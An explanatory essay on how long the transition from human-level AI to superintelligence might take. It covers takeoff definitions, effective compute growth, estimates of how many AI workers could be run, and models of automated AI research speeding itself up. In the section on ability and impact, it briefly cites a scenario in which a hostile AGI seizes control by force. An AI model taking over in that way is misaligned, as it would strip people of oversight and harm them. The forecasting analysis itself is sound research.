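# From human-level AI to superintelligence: how long the transition might take

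## What exactly is being timed?

In AI research, *takeoff* is the period between one specified level of AI and a higher one. The lower level is usually human-level AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), which does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. The higher level is superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), which is far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of a takeoff is how long it lasts. Estimates run from under a year to many decades, partly because people choose different start and end points.

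The case for a short takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

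*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that machines could design successors more intelligent than themselves. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it could design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of AI: at least as intelligent as an average human, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He excludes cases in which something stops the machines from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

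This reasoning gives an order of events but no dates. Each machine might be a little or a lot better than the one that designed it, and designing the next one might take a week or ten years. Chalmers allowed "decades" for each step above human level, though he said "years" would not be unreasonable. He chose the longer figure to be conservative and did not derive it.

### Where the period begins and ends

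*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines the two levels more precisely than most. Its AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its ASI reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the workforce of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The ASI also finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

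Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. They concede that a system at expert level in every field, and no better, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, though it would fall well short of that bar. They also let a collective count as one system. If AI stopped improving at the level of a single person, but companies could run millions or billions of copies at great speed, they find it hard to deny that the whole would be superintelligent. On that view, buying and running more computers would cover some of the distance between AGI and ASI.

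The educational site AISafety.info suggests that human intelligence may occupy a small part of a much larger range. It notes that in chess and Go, AI went from matching the best players to far surpassing them in a matter of years. These games are a fair precedent for how quickly a machine can cross the human range in one skill, but they have exact rules and indisputable scores, and neither involves anything comparable to out-researching a corporation.

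The start and end of the transition are both hard to date because AI does not pass the human level on every task at once. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. Someone who starts the clock when a system passes the human median on most tasks may start it years before someone who waits for the remaining tasks. At the other end, a system could outdo an entire field of mathematicians while still running a laboratory badly.

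People already disagree about whether AI has reached human level. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On Ball's view, the transition to superintelligence had already begun. Cotra proposed agreeing on clearer milestones.

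### Rival clocks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his three classes as a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. He defined the rate of improvement as the effort going into making the system smarter divided by how hard it is to make it smarter. After a point he called the crossover, most of that effort comes from the system itself. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected the effort to increase sharply and thought the difficulty probably would not.

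The guide usefully objects that many tools help their makers a little without setting off runaway improvement. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, Google's own work speeds up by about 0.05%. Bostrom needs a reason to think that AI would supply most of the inputs to its own improvement, and the guide argues that the reasons he gives are too loose to establish this. His categories of transition speed are also coarse. Three months and nine years both count as moderate, though a government could do much more in nine years.

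Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy times an earlier period. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that there are enough computers to run AI in place of every human worker on the task, which is a stronger condition than one AI being able to do it.

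Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The world economy was worth about $100 trillion and half of that went to labour, so by his rough arithmetic AI at 20% could add a fifth of that half, or about $10 trillion a year, to world output. His interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. He thought the real disagreement was about the earlier period, and his best guess for the later one, from AGI to superintelligence, was less than a year.

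In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output rather than intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) He cares about how much warning people get, and in a slow takeoff they live through several years of startling growth before growth becomes overwhelming. The research group AI Impacts checked the test against history in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* and found only two apparent cases of output doubling that abruptly. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, for which records are much sparser, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be unlike nearly all of recorded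 economic history, though estimates of output in 4000 BC are not very reliable.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how Christiano's test can also classify a takeoff as "fast" when the technology advanced gradually. If the AI-driven part of the economy starts tiny and grows steadily faster than everything else, it barely affects total output for years. World output then jumps when the AI-driven part becomes most of the total.

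### Ability and effect

The transition can be timed by growth in what AI systems can do or by growth in what they actually change. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* calls the first capability takeoff and the second impact takeoff. He measures impact takeoff mainly by world output, for instance as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He considers impact more important but also harder to forecast, because more things influence it.

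AI's economic impact can lag behind its capabilities or grow faster than they do. Regulation, safety worries and equipment shortages might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Physical production also requires more than thinking, and in Davidson's model, going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than double. Impact can grow faster than capabilities if businesses adopt advanced systems more quickly than they adopted earlier, less capable ones, because years of delayed change then arrive together. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a hostile AGI seizes control by force, so nobody could see the takeover coming by watching output.

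Survey forecasts vary widely depending on which milestone is being timed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Most people would expect adoption to take less than the 69 years between these dates, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift such answers by ten or fifteen years. Agreeing on definitions would not settle the disagreement either, since they report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

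### Effective compute

Most attempts to calculate a takeoff need a single quantity that grows as AI improves. The usual choice is *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, they have in effect doubled their number of chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra's 2020 forecast used this measure, and Davidson then added the effect of AI on AI research itself.

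Growth in effective compute has three sources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year; researchers measured this, for example, by tracking how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The product of the three is 11.25, which the team rounds down to ten. Every figure is uncertain, and one estimate for recent models puts the gain from algorithms alone at sixfold a year. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade.

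Davidson's framework treats every software advance as a reduction in the computing needed for a task, so it can't represent a discovery that makes possible something the old methods couldn't do with any amount of computing. Effective compute is also an input, so its growth alone doesn't show how fast ability grows. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then growing effective compute tenfold a year produces steady progress of one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open which is closer to the truth.

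They also leave open whether the growth itself will speed up. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in faster-than-exponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. If human-level AIs do that work and run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

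Hyperbolic growth cannot physically reach infinity, and in practice some obstacle slows it much sooner. World output accelerated and then slowed. Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists its successive doubling times since the year 0 as roughly 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these doublings ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that was slower still.

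### One future on every clock

This hypothetical timeline counts years from the moment AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In year 2, AI is adding $5 trillion a year to world output. In year 6, it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and annual world economic growth reaches 5%. By year 9, it could replace professionals at every cognitive task, and in year 10 it outperforms tens of thousands of experts given ten years to work. Building factories and power stations and getting permits takes longer, so growth doesn't reach 20% until year 14 or 30%, about ten times the recent rate, until year 17.

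| What someone times | Start | Stop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional level at every cognitive task, to superintelligence | Year 9 | Year 10 | 1 year |
| Median human level at most tasks, to superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |
| World growth of 5% a year, to 20% (*Takeoff speeds report*) | Year 6 | Year 14 | 8 years |
| AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to 100% (Open Philanthropy) | Year 0 | Year 9 | 9 years |
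| AI adding $5 trillion a year, to tenfold growth (*Takeoff speeds report*) | Year 2 | Year 17 | 15 years |

Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, whether he started from year 6 or year 9. By Christiano's test it is slow, because world output more than doubles over years 14 to 17 and has not yet doubled within any single year. Suppose instead that AI improves on the same schedule, but governments keep it out of most industries until the end of year 16. Growth stays at 3% until they lift the ban, and then output doubles in twelve months. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast.

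## How much more efficient must AI become to match all human work?

Genewein and colleagues would count millions or billions of human-level AIs working together as a superintelligence, so one way to estimate the length of the transition is to ask how soon companies could run that many. By a rough calculation, OpenAI has about one 180th of the computing power it would need to run a human-level AI for every employed person in the world. At recent rates of improvement, it would be able to run that many in two to four years. These estimates assume that a human-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and it could easily need ten times as much.

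### From tokens to workers

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To convert computing power into an equivalent number of human workers, researchers divide the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens an AI needs to do one person's daily work.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The tokens needed for one researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI gets as much done in eight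 hours as a researcher does, but it may get more or less done.

The research institute Epoch AI used the same method in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) and estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for running models, enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day and added an allowance for other uses of OpenAI's models, which gave about 20 trillion tokens a day. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

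The number of tokens equivalent to a human working day is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

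Some earlier estimates compared computers with the brain instead. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's computers in 2025 matched only about 100,000 people. The token method seems better because it can start from work AIs have done, whereas nobody knows how many operations a brain performs.

Even so, the number of tokens per working day could rise a lot as AIs take on longer jobs. An AI agent plans, runs other programs, reads the results and tries again, and every step uses tokens. Coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code, according to a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that Quartz reported on in May 2026.

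### Closing the gap

The International Labour Organization projects that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be out of work in 2026 (Lennon, 2026, UN News). That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have jobs. Dividing 3.6 billion by Chan and colleagues' 20 million gives the 180-fold gap.

The number of years needed to close the gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Genewein and colleagues' figures give two possible growth factors. Better chips (1.5-fold a year) and better algorithms (threefold) together cut the cost of a given amount of AI work at least fourfold each year. If spending on hardware also keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total amount of AI work grows about tenfold a year.

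| AI workers OpenAI could run now | Gap to 3.6 billion | Time at 4-fold a year | Time at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 18-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 million | 180-fold | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 million | 1,800-fold | 5.4 years | 3.3 years |

The workforce estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but the times differ by only two or three years, because growth this fast produces a tenfold increase every year or two. Sustaining the tenfold rate for 2.3 years would also require yearly spending on hardware to rise about eightfold. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, so if the whole industry's spending grew at this rate, it would soon reach trillions.

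Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, provide a check on this result that doesn't depend on tokens per working day. They used shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many agents the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run at once. For the most capable models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 million to 171 million agents. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That leaves a 5-fold to 26-fold gap at the end of 2027, which would take another 0.7 to 2.3 years to close at the same growth rates.

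By both methods, therefore, the crossing point comes around 2029 or 2030, provided that human-level AI exists by then and costs no more to run than today's models. But the results agree less closely than they appear to, because Li and Bye count the whole industry's new chips, including those for training and experiments, while Chan and colleagues count only what one company uses to run its models. Li and Bye also measure work in hours, and an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

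### How fast is running AI getting cheaper?

Of the three rates, the gain from algorithms is the most uncertain. The threefold figure is based partly on training, for which researchers have a decade of data, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of *inference* (running a model after training). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that inference efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. If chips also improve but spending doesn't grow, the 180-fold gap would close in a little over six years at the low end of that interval and a little over two years at the high end.

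Prices have fallen faster than this. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. It has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of their examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question.

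But a company can lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit, which doesn't give it any more computing power. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers account for much of the rest. The fourfold rate in the table is therefore a reasonable reading of the price data, and 13-fold would be too generous.

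*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell. Zhu's result depends heavily on which benchmarks are used to measure quality. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by a factor of about 1.6.

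These findings are compatible. Roodman holds performance fixed and finds the cheapest model that achieves it, while Zhu tracks buyers who keep moving to newer models that do more work on each task. Once human-level AI exists, Roodman's measure is the better guide to how fast its running cost will fall. Zhu's result is a reason to expect that cost to start high.

The figures for hardware are firmer. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, close to the 3.75-fold implied by Genewein and colleagues' rates for chips and spending. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on computing is growing faster than that at the leading companies, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold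 at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Raw computing power may also understate how many agents the chips can run. When an agent works through a long document or task, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One year is a short record, but if agent capacity kept growing at that rate and better algorithms still added a threefold gain each year, the 180-fold gap would close in about two years.

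### A decade of cheaper thinking

Genewein and colleagues extend these trends for ten years. At the tenfold rate, a company that can run one copy of an AI today could by then run more copies than there are people. The fourfold rate, which assumes no growth in spending, would still make the same AI work about a million times cheaper. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

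They call the result *cognitive industrialization*, in which the thinking that today's AIs can do becomes a commodity that people buy from interchangeable suppliers, as they buy electricity. In one of their examples, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If these trends continue, almost anyone could eventually commission work on that scale for a few dollars. This requires no further advance in what the best models can do, so it could happen even if AI never reached superintelligence.

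Companies might not put all the savings into a larger workforce. They could use much of the extra computing power to develop new AI or run simulations that generate training data. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI might lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, and neither could safely rely on last year's model. Genewein and colleagues accept that such uses would slow the fall in costs, but they think considerable commoditization is likely even if their estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude.

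### Why a headcount is not output

AI could match the number of human workers without matching what they produce, because many of the 3.6 billion farm, build, cook or nurse, and an AI in a data centre can't do the physical part of those jobs without robots. A fairer target might be the number of people who work mainly with information. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million such workers in the United States, five times Chan and colleagues' AI workforce. By the same arithmetic, closing that gap would take 1.2 years at the fourfold rate and 0.7 years at the tenfold rate.

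Some purely mental tasks may still need people, and extra AI workers add little once those tasks limit output. Tadepalli models a research laboratory in which AI can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. Suppose the laboratory can run the equivalent of a hundred AI researchers for each human one, but AI can do only half of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how poorly tasks substitute for one another, the laboratory produces about 5.5 times as much as its people could alone. An infinite number of AI researchers would raise this only to 5.9 times. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, a hundred AI researchers per person would raise it to 68 times. Once the laboratory has that many AI researchers, it gains far more from making them capable of more tasks than from adding more of them.

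Additional workers also become less valuable as they become more plentiful. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that debugging work that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100 cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. This difference encourages companies to use AI wherever it works, but they will use it for the most valuable jobs first. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, prices will fall and there won't be enough worthwhile work for all the agents.

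In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This is good evidence that today's AI work is worth buying, but it doesn't help much in estimating what the three-billionth AI worker would be worth.

The largest uncertainty is probably how much human-level AI will cost to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed level of performance got cheaper, but running the best models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If the first human-level AI needs ten times as much computing per working day as today's models, OpenAI could run 2 million AI workers instead of 20 million. Each tenfold increase in that requirement adds 1.7 years at the fourfold annual rate and one year at the tenfold rate.

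Li and Bye's estimate of how many employees' hours AI chips could supply depends heavily on the choice of model. The same chips could supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million employees if they ran the most capable models, or of 8 billion if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Eight billion is more than twice the number of people with jobs, but nobody would say that chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro could do all human work.

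### Would billions of human-level workers be a superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts. An AI workforce would outnumber them very early, since Chan and colleagues' central estimate of its size is 20 million. The harder requirement is to do in about a year what takes those experts ten years. Hiring more people often doesn't speed up a project that much, because some steps have to wait for others.

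AI workers have an advantage over human workers because a company can run fewer of them at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described a scenario in which a leading company runs a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Each copy could do 50 years of thinking in a year, although laboratory experiments and factory work would take as long as before. Copies could also share what they learn, so a lesson from one customer's project could reach every copy. Human organisations share lessons slowly and lose much of what they have learned when people leave.

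The objection is that some problems need a better mind, and more minds of the same quality won't solve them. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard economic models of research add up everyone's effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and Chan and colleagues also doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. If they are right, a billion AIs as capable as the median person might clear a backlog of routine work without producing the ideas of one outstanding scientist.

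This objection is much weaker if the copies are themselves outstanding. Chan and colleagues' 20 million are equivalent to *top* human researchers, and no human institution has ever had even a small fraction of that number. Coordination would still limit them. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results. Billions of expert-level AIs would probably amount to a superintelligence on problems that split into many parts, such as checking every plausible drug target or searching all the world's software for flaws. On a problem that depends on one new idea, they might be only somewhat better than the best human field.

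AI research needs far fewer than 3.6 billion workers. Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025, including people who do no research. The low end of Chan and colleagues' range, 2 million, is 200 times that. They estimate that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would make the AI research workforce another hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

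## Would automated AI research speed itself up or run out of easy gains?

Once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could put the equivalent of millions of researchers to work on improving AI. If they find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies, which should find the next improvement sooner. But that improvement will probably be harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, progress accelerates without any new hardware, which is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

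Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the possibilities with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, and progress keeps slowing down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second doubling takes six weeks, the third takes about five, and an infinite number of doublings fits into eight months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months.

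### The equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest between effort and difficulty. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast quality improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × E^λ, which is easier to interpret.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage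 halves each time the software gets twice as good.

Today E depends mostly on how many people companies hire. Under full automation it depends on A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

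This ratio, the *returns to research effort*, is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson work out what different values would mean if λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Days taken by each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
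| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

In all three cases, software ends up 32 times better. Even with r at 0.7, where progress is slowing down, this takes less than a year. Eth and Davidson think that is very roughly as fast as leading AI systems improved in 2025, when new hardware also contributed.

An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, but people might keep r close to 1 by imposing restrictions when progress feels too fast and lifting them when it feels too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. An r above 1 cannot last forever, because software must eventually approach physical limits.

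### Harder ideas do not settle the matter

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 because earlier models didn't fit American growth. Those models had in effect set β at 0 and λ at 1, so doubling the number of researchers should have doubled the growth rate. Instead, growth had stayed about the same or declined while the number of researchers rose enormously. Jones's explanation was that ideas had become harder to find. In a later review of growth theory, he mentions that AI could take over from human researchers as one reason growth might pick up again.

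Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in particular industries. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, for the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

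Automated research could speed itself up even if ideas are getting much harder to find, as long as r is above 1. When research output and input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the research effort behind it grew by about 7%, so r for chips was about 5. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives about 0.3. Chip progress didn't speed itself up, despite the high r, because denser chips didn't replace the engineers who designed them. Companies had to hire more engineers for each new generation, and the supply of engineers grew slowly. Full automation would remove that constraint in AI research.

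The figure for the whole economy is also less certain than it seems. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to the same US data and couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, so the belief that research drives growth has to rest on other grounds. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that researchers still produce valuable inventions at the old rate, and that growth is slow because markets have become worse at turning those inventions into productivity. If that is right, an r of 0.3 is a poor guide to AI research, because an AI company can use its own discoveries as soon as it makes them, without waiting for customers to switch suppliers.

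### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson argue that r for AI software is probably above 1, because efficiency has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two trends. The efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months, while the cost of running them halves about every four months, though some of that fall in cost reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

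To compare this kind of progress with the effort behind it, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Erdil and colleagues, who estimated r for several kinds of software. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for the logic programs. From these and other figures, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4, then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed supply of hardware.

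The exception is computer chess, where the central estimate was 0.8. This estimate deserves more weight than each of the other four because the data are far better. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a public record of how strong each version was, so Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its progress between 2013 and 2024. For each of the other fields, they had one average growth rate. They measured effort on Stockfish by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day to check proposed improvements. A quick calculation can be misleading, since dividing Stockfish's 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% growth in testing gives an r of 2.4, three times the figure from the full analysis. However, the margin of error for chess extends slightly above 1, and a program that only plays chess may be a poor model for one that does research.

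Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. They measured software quality by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and research effort by publication records from OpenAlex, a database of academic work. They started with a very wide range of possible values for λ and β and narrowed it by checking which values could have produced the observed growth.

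The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it may seem. Ho worked on both sets of estimates, which use the same method and similar data, and Eth and Davidson's case depends heavily on the earlier set. A flaw in the method would affect all of these studies.

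### Ten times faster in 17 months?

To estimate how soon progress would speed up, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 because the workforce is larger, and roughly halves it because ideas are harder to find. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

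For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about eight and a half times, which they round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace for training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. All nine take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 at a constant pace. By then, AI would be making a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

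The weak point in this calculation is λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and it is hard to see how that could happen. Adding a second, equally good team might double the rate of discovery if the two teams never duplicated each other's work. Economists therefore usually assume λ is at most 1, and Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort. In their own analysis of chess, λ was only 0.39. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r is 0.99 and the acceleration disappears.

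But lowering λ and leaving β alone would be a mistake. In a note to their article, Ho and Whitfill say that a λ above 1 is unrealistic and explain that they had too little data to determine either exponent. They had only one growth rate for each field, which can't determine two unknowns. They started with a wide range for both exponents, centred on 1 and including values above 1. Because software had improved faster than research effort had grown, λ had to be larger than β to fit the data, and the estimates put λ above 1 and β close to 1. When Erdil and colleagues applied the method to computer vision, the 90% interval for λ ran from 0.29 to 6.02.

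The data mostly determine the ratio between λ and β, so anyone who assumes a lower λ should lower β in proportion. The table repeats the calculation with this adjustment.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1% longer | Never |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 18% shorter | 23 months |
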